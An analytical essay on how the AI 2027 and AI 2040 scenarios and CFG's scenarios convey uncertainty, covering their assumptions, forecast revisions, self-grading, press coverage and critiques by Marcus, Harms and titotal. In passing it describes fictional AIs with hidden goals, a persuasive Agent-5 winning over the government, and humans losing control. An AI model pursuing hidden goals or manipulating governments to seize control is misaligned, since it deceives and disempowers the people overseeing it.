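The "probably" about alignment comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The last assumption has the weakest support. *Additional research for Plan A* states that its authors are "especially uncertain about" the part of the scenario on American governance, because it is a social and political question outside their expertise.

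Some of the estimates rely on other assumptions. A commenter on the same post quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This 80% range assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, which is also one of the plan's premises. The post adds that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

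The argument that an enforced tie would suit China also depends on how the race is going. According to a reply on the team's behalf in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if China didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States might then want a deal more. These are clearly stated conditions that would count against the forecast, and people can watch for them.

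Alexander describes three ways in which delay could undermine the deal, even if both countries sign it in good faith:

- Relations could sour. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project using hidden chips could eventually catch up.
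- Chips and algorithms could improve until someone could train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, which inspectors could not keep track of.

These risks explain why the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. If the scenario's estimated 48% chance of failure over ten years is spread evenly, the deal has about a 6% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting from 2029 to the handover to AI in 2040 is 0.52^1.1 ≈ 49%, and its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.52⁵ ≈ 4%. Even after both governments have signed, the deal is therefore about as likely to fail before the handover as to last until it, as it does in the main story.

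How bad a failure would be matters as much as how likely it is. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Tom Davidson's warning that the plan lets computing power build up like "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies or governments could use all of that computing power for AI research, and the race to superintelligence could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. The reviewer replies that researchers would know more about alignment by then, which would reduce the danger. *Additional research for Plan A* responds to the objection by suggesting another version of the plan, in which governments mainly limit computing power and put less effort into limiting algorithms.

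The reviewer also estimates about a 70% chance for each of two assumptions, that the plan would lead to many AIs of similar ability and that reliable lie detection would arrive in time. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 49%. The reviewer also notes that one of the plan's backup measures for 2035 is to make deals with misaligned AIs, even though people in the story can't reliably tell whether an AI is lying until 2037.

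Listing an assumption doesn't show how likely it is. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Zvi quotes, names four premises: very rapid AI progress, alignment that is currently very difficult, AI that can replace most human work, and good global government. Masley has "zero clue" about any of them, but found it surprisingly hard to fault the conclusions drawn from them. That is a fair verdict on the reasoning, but it leaves open whether the scenario is likely.

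### The assumptions behind each CFG scenario

CFG takes a simpler approach and puts a list headed "Baseline assumptions" before the first dated passage of each scenario. Plateau has four:

- AI models run out of good training data, so extra computing power brings much smaller gains.
- AI agents keep failing at long and complicated tasks.
- Businesses take years to adopt AI for anything complex.
- Investors lose interest in ever-larger projects.

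The list for Big AI, in which a few companies dominate, begins instead with the assumptions that AI agents become capable enough to transform whole industries but still need human supervision, and that access to computing power decides who makes progress. A policymaker can compare the lists to see what the researchers are unsure about. For example, Plateau and Big AI rest on conflicting assumptions about whether more computing power will keep bringing large gains. Each list also suggests what to watch for. If bigger training runs keep producing much better models, Plateau's first assumption is wrong.

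CFG's researchers state the assumptions as facts, in the same confident present tense as the story. They attach no probabilities and don't say what would happen if only one assumption failed. Plateau's four assumptions are closely connected. Investors lose interest partly because AI has not transformed the economy, and it has not done so partly because agents are unreliable. A reader who treated the four as independent, each with a 50% chance, would put the chance of all four at 6%, which is probably too low because the first two coming true would make the others much more likely.

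A separate section on current trends gives the researchers' reasons for thinking the assumptions might come true, and CFG collects further sources in another section on background evidence. The lists are short and appear near the story, so people are more likely to read them than a supplement.

### Whether anyone reads the notes

The evidence suggests that many readers miss this material, but doesn't measure how many. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that "a lot of people" seem to have missed the existence of the supplements, which he thinks turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to debate. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter answers part of a critique by quoting forecasts from footnotes 9 and 10 of the website version (2 and 3 on LessWrong). The critic may have missed these footnotes, or may have read them and found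 them unconvincing.

The comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* show more clearly that even readers interested enough to argue about a plan can miss an important assumption. One commenter objected at length that Plan A does nothing to slow the search for better algorithms. A reply called this overstated and pointed to passages about slowing it. The first commenter later admitted to having only skimmed the scenario, adding that there is a "rhetorical advantage to replying quickly". Another commenter doubted that a better algorithm would be dangerous without a great deal of computing power, then withdrew the point after noticing that the plan slows algorithmic progress while letting computing power grow.

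Many more people will know these scenarios only from summaries. Zvi expects most people who discuss Plan A not to read it, and predicts the five points that will survive: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it if someone cheats, and expect rapid change anyway. None of the five is an assumption or a way the deal could fail. Axios reduced the plan to "slow everything down", which Zvi considers technically correct but easy to misunderstand. The author of *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* wrote it because the original is so long that many people who should read it won't. (Newspapers summarized *AI 2027* in much the same way.)

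Changing the format can also remove notes. The website for *AI 2027* offers audio and video versions, in which the audience cannot click to open a note. A narrator has to interrupt the story to read the notes or leave them out. The AI Futures Project says *AI 2040* is available as audio and on phones but is "significantly better" on a computer. Kokotajlo also deleted an expandable note about OpenBrain's plan for aligning Agent-3 from the LessWrong version of *AI 2027* because the formatting would not work there.

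Most of the footnotes support the story or add to it, so readers who skip them all miss more reasons to believe it than reasons to doubt it. These readers may find the story poorly supported and still overestimate how confident its authors are. The websites could record how often visitors open each note, but neither the AI Futures Project nor CFG appears to have published such figures.

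## Revisions, scoring and press coverage after publication

Authors can also show uncertainty after publication, by publicly revising their forecasts and grading their predictions against events. Revisions show readers how far new evidence moves the authors, whereas a disclaimer states how unsure they are. *AI 2027* has received both revisions and grades from its authors, mostly on the AI Futures Project's blog, but its story remains set in 2027.

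### Nineteen months of changing dates

At first, the forecasts moved to later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025, the end of 2029 by August and 2030 by November. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035 over the same months. On November 22, Kokotajlo and colleagues added the note to their introduction explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

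On December 31, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full coding automation 3–5 years later than the earlier model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. An early version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gave the difference as about 3 years. Both figures compare models, and the forecasters' own views moved by different amounts. In a comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo described his own shift as "more like from 2027 to 2029".

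A month later, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in reply to press coverage of the new model. It shows that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. These shifts were much larger than the delays to the forecasts in 2025.

In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The table gives median dates for full coding automation, which the project now defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

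| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | A harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | The same |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. New data from METR suggested that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as Kokotajlo had previously estimated. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, this cut alone brings the forecast forward by log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months, about a third of the total shift.

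In August, the forecasters added two new methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

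log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

and leads to May 2028. His overall forecast was half a year earlier, because it also used a fuller model in which AI speeds up its own development. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" as a result.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, close to 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, in August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. On November 10 they announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also gave a 35–65%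 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

An event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, so a single surprise doesn't prove a model wrong. The forecasters still took this one as a sign of a fault in their model and looked for the cause. The agreement between methods in August was also weaker evidence than it had seemed, because the same three people had guessed the inputs for every method.

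The November update could itself be too strong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 times, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times. Several of the update's simple extrapolations give late 2027, one gives mid-2028, and the fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many other people revised their forecasts after the METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. These revisions add less support than independent ones would, because they respond to the same report.

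Revisions in both directions are some evidence against bias. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, so a date that slips by a year every year suggests bias. The subtitle of the April update was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But the size of the revisions shows that the medians aren't precise to the nearest year. Lifland's median for AGI moved four years later during 2025, and he has since reversed most of that shift. His published ranges were also wide. In August, his 80% range for full coding automation ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

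### How the authors graded their predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Their method is to write a detailed path into the future, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then estimate how fast they are moving along it. The result is a multiplier, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest case,

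pace = time the story takes to reach a level ÷ time the real world takes.

The value of the leading AI company is an example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The story has valuations of $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six. By this rough calculation the pace was a third. Other measures did better or worse:

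| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (72% at the start) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The result depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, which gave them a worse score of 58–66%. They did this because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of how close AGI is than AI's abilities are, which is a reasonable argument.

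The multiplier turns into a new date as follows:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the date in the story) ÷ pace.

The story's takeoff lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would last from 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would start in about May 2027 at 84% and in about April 2028 at 58%, so the choice of average moves the start by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the range further, to mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

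Some scores depend on the forecast used for comparison. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model that matches the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. Uplift scored badly because the project had set its figure for early 2025 too high. The project explains that METR had not yet published a study of how AI affected programmers' speed. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so although uplift rose during 2025, it had hardly moved when measured against the story.

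The qualitative grades are more generous and harder to interpret. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification as still true, but admitted that it was already true when they wrote it and was "an easy one". They were less sure about their prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, but users had partly provoked it, and a footnote to the story had excluded behavior that users provoked.

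*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outside reader six months after publication, gave a somewhat more favorable assessment than the authors did. It put events about one month behind the story, or at about 83% of the story's pace. One late result was a score on a computer-use test, which the story had expected by August and an AI system exceeded on October 3.

The authors raised their own estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. These figures are not fully comparable with the one from February. For the August grading, they dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had counted against them. They calculated that full coding automation would come in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace.

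They also reported clear misses, with the largest numerical error on how much the public cares about AI. The survey they chose showed no increase, but they believe AI has become much more prominent and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its AI companies' research, which as far as they can tell has not happened. The same chapter was more accurate in placing China's best company six months behind the American leader, as the measured gap was about four months.

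### Behind the story and ahead of it

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues say that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the story. Progress as a whole can still be behind, because the gradings average many measures since April 2025, while the November figure covers a single quantity at a single time.

Real-world progress can be behind the story's schedule and still be catching up. If overall progress kept to 75% of the story's pace until November 2026, the real world had covered about 0.75 × 19 ≈ 14 months of the story in 19 months, which would put it at about June 2026 in the story, five months behind. But if AI was speeding up research as much in November 2026 as it does in the story in April 2027, the gap would have started to close.

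The newer figure also uses later and better evidence. Uplift was among the weakest measures in the August grading, when the authors relied on surveys and private estimates, whereas METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. One calculation in the November update assumes that uplift was only 1.2 times in May. If so, most of the speed-up came in the following six months, largely after the data in the August grading. Alternatively, the authors may have been underestimating uplift all along. They reached no firm conclusion about why their model had missed it.

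The finding also applies to only one company, and the rest of the scenario depends on the acceleration continuing. A temporary burst of progress would put events ahead of the scenario on this measure for a few months, after which they would fall behind again.

### Headlines about a postponed doomsday

Few people read the updates themselves, and the press reported the December model as a change to the date of humanity's end. According to the AI Futures Project, Inc. magazine reported that an expert who had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. An early copy of the project's reply, kept by the Longterm Wiki, also lists the Washington Post headline "The world has a few more years". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

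Kokotajlo had not predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the story, nearly everyone dies in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030. The new model forecasts what AI will be able to do and gives no extinction date that could be postponed, as The Independent correctly reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. According to Lifland on AXRP, Kokotajlo also still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so people could hope for "a few more years", but the forecast did not guarantee them.

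The AI Futures Project's main complaint is that journalists compared the old modal year with a new median or with the output of the new model. Such a comparison can show a delay even when the forecaster has not changed any probabilities. In the invented forecast for a superhuman coder used earlier, the modal year is 2027 and the median is 2029, so quoting the mode one year and the median the next would suggest a two-year delay. The Independent compared 2027 with the 2030s for coding and gave 2034 for superintelligence. It described this as a delay of about three years, although its own dates for superintelligence are more than six years apart. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

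Journalists also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, and Lifland told AXRP that a label beside the graphs explained this. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The articles were often more accurate than their headlines. The Independent called 2027 the "most likely year" and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article explained that the delay concerned AI's ability to code autonomously, and that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The quotation in The Independent's headline came from Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who disagrees with the timeline. He had said that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody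 works out how to make it safe, but the headline left out the condition.

The project accepts part of the blame, conceding that it did not report its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors say they wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

Lifland thinks the scenario's title was "definitely a contributing factor" in how much people focused on timelines, though not the only one. The effect was larger than the team expected. He sees a benefit in many readers coming to think AGI could arrive soon, which was part of the message. But some fixated on the exact year 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast.

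In November the project again put the year in a title, subtitling its update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down appears only in the text. Nine days later, the website Defense One ran *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who read only the headlines would have seen experts postpone the danger in January and bring it forward in November, without learning that both dates had been inside the forecasters' ranges throughout.

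### The 2021 scenario and other people's forecasts

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has been tested against events for longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that it got many things wrong but call it surprisingly successful overall. They credit it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in writing), greater use of computing power when a model answers a question, broad export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

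In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander is just as impressed but lists some misses besides the early result in Diplomacy. The story predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. It also had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. The export controls are therefore a success on one list and an error on the other, because the story got the event right but the date wrong. Neither list covers every prediction in the story, so a success rate can't be calculated from them, and both come from the people who were presenting Kokotajlo's next scenario. The successes are still impressive for 2021, when few people were predicting any of this.

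A wrong forecast can still be more accurate than the alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

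Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. It projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

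Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate of these forecasts. The overall judgment relies on the authors' own estimate of 70–90%, so it isn't an independent check, although the revenue comparison is. AI also advanced unusually fast during the period covered, which favors anyone who expected fast progress, whatever their reasons. Still, Todd's results are a good answer to critics who dismissed the scenario's pace as hype. Someone who had used *AI 2027* to plan for 2026 would have been less surprised than someone who relied on the superforecasters.

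### What a score can and cannot test

Scoring works best on claims with a date and a number, such as a benchmark result or a company's revenue. Enough of these can show whether a forecaster usually expects events too early or too late. A pace multiplier assumes that events are following the story's path at some speed, so it can't show that the story is wrong about China if China never merges its AI companies.

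Some claims have no agreed measure. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors could grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The claim that Agent-4 has hidden goals, which decide how the story in *AI 2027* ends, is hard to grade for the same reason.

Probability forecasts of a takeover are also hard to score. Checking a forecaster's 70% forecasts requires many of them, about 70% of which should come true, but a takeover happens at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 70% chance and another 30%. If it doesn't happen, the result favors the second by 7 to 3, which is weak evidence of better judgment. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. The project's forecasts are also conditional on nobody slowing AI down. If governments slow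 it down in 2027, events will never show whether the November forecast was right.

A good score on the early chapters makes the later ones more believable, because a fast takeoff needs the rapid progress that comes before it. But the two endings share every event up to the committee's vote in October 2027, so even a perfect match until then would support both equally.

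## The argument that detail still breeds overconfidence, and the replies

Some critics think a vivid scenario makes readers overconfident even when its authors publish disclaimers, probabilities, alternative endings, notes and revisions. Their argument has three premises:

- People judge how likely a story is partly by how well it hangs together.
- Added detail can make a story hang together better, although it can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged.
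- Disclaimers and notes do not undo the effect.

It follows that readers of a detailed scenario will believe it more than they should.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments support the claim that people can judge a story more likely when it has more detail, and it is a theorem that added detail cannot make a story more probable. None of the critics discussed here ran an experiment to test whether disclaimers help. The conclusion that detail breeds overconfidence also assumes that readers were not too skeptical to begin with, which critics rarely state. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of an AI takeover, and a story raises someone's credence from 1% to 5%. The story may have worked through a bias, but its reader is still underconfident.

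### Yudkowsky on the burden of detail

The general argument is older than these scenarios and comes from the same community. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, warned that people may accept a large set of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong.

One of the essay's examples, in the copy on Read the Sequences, is an experiment from 1981 about President Reagan. Of the participants, 68% thought Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support for local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people average the plausibility of the two claims when they should multiply. Say the cut has a chance of 1 in 2 and the support for mothers 1 in 16. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

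1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

Someone who averaged the claims' probabilities would answer 28%, more than four times the chance of the unlikely claim alone. Readers of an AI scenario could make the same mistake. The early chapters about chatbots and datacenters are easy to believe, and they may make a secret deal between two AIs seem more likely than it would on its own.

Yudkowsky recommends taking the details apart and asking how the author knows each one. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology arms race that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement, for example, he would ask how the futurist knows it will be China. *AI 2027* also makes China the rival, and it gives a partial answer. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and a leading company six months behind, so it has both a reason to steal a model and the means to use one. The scenario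 gives no comparable reason for setting the theft in February 2027.

He also suggests that forecasters treat the word "and" as a warning and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. That rule is too crude for a long story, because ten added details would cut its probability by a factor of a million even if some of them followed almost automatically from the rest.

Eighteen years later Yudkowsky co-wrote the Sable story, which is full of such details. The story is consistent with the essay because he and his co-author ask readers to believe only its ending.

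### Marcus's objections, checked against the text

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario a work of fiction made to look like science. He mentions the Linda problem and complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues neither describe other scenarios nor estimate how likely they are.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do describe other scenarios, contrary to the complaint that they don't. *AI 2027* has two endings, as Marcus acknowledges in a footnote. In their notes, they also describe a more optimistic story in which AIs keep reasoning in honest English, and they mention "many other 'branches'" that they explored while writing.

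The complaint about likelihoods is mostly right. The scenario gives no probability for either ending, for the alternatives in the notes or for the story as a whole. In the PDF, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the early arrival of superintelligence "strikingly plausible", which could mean 10% or 60%. The supplements give probabilities, but mainly for dates and the pace of takeoff. Marcus calls the timelines supplement thoughtful. He says it allows for much later dates, and objects that the thriller-like main text never conveys this doubt. He is right about the main text, but the notes beside it do convey the doubt.

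The text of AI 2027 contradicts two of Marcus's other objections. He dismisses "neuralese recurrence" as "whatever that is", although an expandable note explains it over several paragraphs and cites a 2024 paper from Meta. He also says the scenario omits the possibility of working with China. But American diplomats discuss an arms control treaty in August 2027, and in the race ending China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, which the United States turns down. Marcus may have meant a joint research project like the one he proposed in 2017, which is a narrower complaint.

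His main argument is a calculation. He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 1 in 26 billion.

Marcus concludes that the chance of AI replacing humanity within a decade, as in the story, is "indistinguishable from zero". His multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on assuming that each step has a 5% chance and that the steps are independent. If each of the eight steps had a 50% chance, the combined chance would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. The steps also depend on one another, since a company that has built reliable AI researchers is much more likely to make the next breakthrough. If the first step has a 5% chance and each later step has a 70% chance given those before it, the combined chance is again about 0.4%, or 100 million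 times Marcus's figure.

Marcus also thinks a late step would push back everything after it, so the scenario underestimates the time left "by years if not decades". He expected AI research agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years. They did arrive later than in the scenario, but by November 2026 the speed-up they gave Anthropic's research was ahead of the scenario's schedule.

Marcus argues that AI 2027 changes the subject when its technical story gets thin, a pattern he credits the novelist Ewan Morrison with helping him spot. For example, readers learn that the president has seen Agent-3 in a briefing and that advisers think AGI is imminent, but not how Agent-3 works. Readers may then believe in Agent-3 because the characters do. A story could plausibly persuade people this way without evidence, even if they had read every disclaimer. But Marcus offers no evidence that readers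 respond like this, and AI 2027 does partly explain how Agent-3 works, in its notes on neuralese and on how Agent-3 learns from its own best work.

### A story in which nothing goes wrong

Max Harms makes a milder version of the charge in the essay for MIRI. Harms thinks humanity will most likely lose control in 2028 and has told many people to read *AI 2027*, but calls the story "unrealistically smooth". In the real world there are tariffs, terrorist attacks, invasions, criminal chief executives and badly written laws. Some surprises speed AI up, but they can't bring it forward by as much as the worst ones can delay it.

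How this affects a forecast depends on how often each kind of surprise happens as well as on its size. Suppose AI would take 24 months if nothing unusual happened. Add a 20% chance of a breakthrough that saves 8 months and a 20% chance of a war or ban that adds 60. The mean rises to

24 − 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 60 ≈ 34 months,

but the median is still 24. The median moves later only if delays are common enough. With a 10% chance of a breakthrough and a 55% chance of some delay, of anywhere from a few months to many years, 24 months could still be the single most likely result although the real wait would probably be longer. Harms believes something like this is true of AI, and puts the median at around 2030 or 2031.

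The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but their biggest surprise since then was an acceleration. A single year is too short to show which kind of surprise is more common.

Harms also predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. Harms thought the scenario should have warned of this prominently, rather than in places like the first footnote.

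One *AI 2027* author has described the scenario as "a conservative position where the trends don't change ...", according to Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*. The reviewer, who expects a superhuman coder some time between 2027 and 2035, considers the scenario's date of March 2027 aggressive. Leaving out surprises is a cautious assumption about events but produces a bold timeline, so calling such a story conservative invites readers to trust its dates too much.

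The reviewer adds that a concrete story can't show how wide the underlying forecasts are. Lifland's 80% range for the extra time required is two weeks to 18 months for one of the abilities a superhuman coder needs, and one month to four years for making the system fast and cheap enough.

### titotal and the timelines model

Marcus, Harms and the Inference reviewer all complain that the story hides the uncertainty in the forecasts behind it. The computational physicist titotal argued that the forecasts themselves were too confident. titotal examined the code and written explanation of only the timelines model, which the authors used to show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was plausible.

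One version of the model used the shrinking doublings described earlier. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter than the last, AI's time horizon becomes infinite after

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

titotal pointed out that the starting time horizon of 15 minutes does not appear in this formula. An AI that could do only a nanosecond's worth of human work would reach infinity on the same day. Someone who ran the model with a start of 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

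The forecasters gave this kind of growth about a 40% chance. The first version of the model fixed one of the numbers that mattered most at exactly 10% in every simulation, so the published range of dates looked wide but left out doubt about that number. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 measurements to show how little the data could establish. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months.

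The more elaborate version of the model began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The forecasters showed a curve fitted to past scores, which suggested that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulations instead used the forecasters' own estimates, and Lifland's covered a much wider range, from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the explanation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the estimates in a table, but still thought it misleading.

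The authors had also shared a graph of AI's progress that did not come from the model. Lifland had meant it to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Kokotajlo and Alexander publicly compared new AI systems with it, and Alexander called it *AI 2027*'s prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion, if anything. Lifland had already begun revising the model, and the newer version let the 10% vary. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that updates had moved the median 1.5 years later. They did not replace the graph on the scenario's website until December, eight months after publication.

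The forecasters did not give way on the central question. The revised model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027, which they considered a serious possibility. They argued that no model could include every important factor and also have data for each, so forecasters have to use judgment. Publishing the least bad model lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. titotal's work is a good example, since nobody could have found these faults in a date given without explanation. But one commenter objected that a model can be the best available and still deserve little trust. Readers need to know whether a model is trustworthy or only the best available.

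Lifland conceded that the timelines supplement did not show prominently how much it relied on intuitive estimates. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because readers outside the forecasting community might then dismiss the work as useless, though he allowed that this could be motivated reasoning. He thought the three forecasters' differing results, shown together at the top, already conveyed some of this reliance on intuition. His worry is reasonable, but it means he was choosing how much doubt to show partly by how readers would react.

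titotal thought even the authors' wide ranges severely underestimated the uncertainty. Later events offer some support, in a direction that few critics expected. The speed-up that surprised the forecasters in November 2026 suggests that their range was too narrow on the fast side.

### One story standing for many

The main defence is that a scenario stands for a whole class of stories that end the same way, so nobody should expect its exact events to happen. In an early comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader named Richard wrote that most people who describe a detailed future mean only that "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* has no chance of coming true as written, but it makes the danger of reckless experiments easy to grasp. Richard also saw the risk that some people would mistake the fictional details for the claim.

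The defence rests on adding up the probabilities of different routes to a takeover. The AI Alignment Forum's short entry *Burdensome Details* explains that any detail an author makes no claim about "can be summed over". If ten routes are mutually exclusive and each has a 2% chance, a takeover is 20% likely. A critic could therefore show that each route was improbable without showing that a takeover was improbable.

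Some notes in *AI 2027* support this reading by identifying details the plot doesn't need. In the race ending, Agent-5 wins over the government. Readers may doubt that any machine could be so persuasive, but *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It also admits that the robot economy's growth is hard to predict. Slower growth would probably delay the events of 2030, but humans have already lost control by then.

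The sum has a limit, however. If all ten routes need the same premise, and that premise has a 10% chance of being true, then

P(takeover by any of the ten) = 0.1 × P(takeover by any of the ten, given the premise) ≤ 0.1.

The ten routes can't each have a 2% chance, because they all depend on a premise that is only 10% likely. Their combined chance is at most 10%, an average of 1% each, and adding an eleventh route with the same premise wouldn't raise that limit. If a takeover is 80% likely when the premise is true, the ten routes total 8%. To get above 10%, the defender needs evidence for the premise or a route that doesn't depend on it. For example, a 5% chance of takeover when the premise is false would add 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 12.5%.

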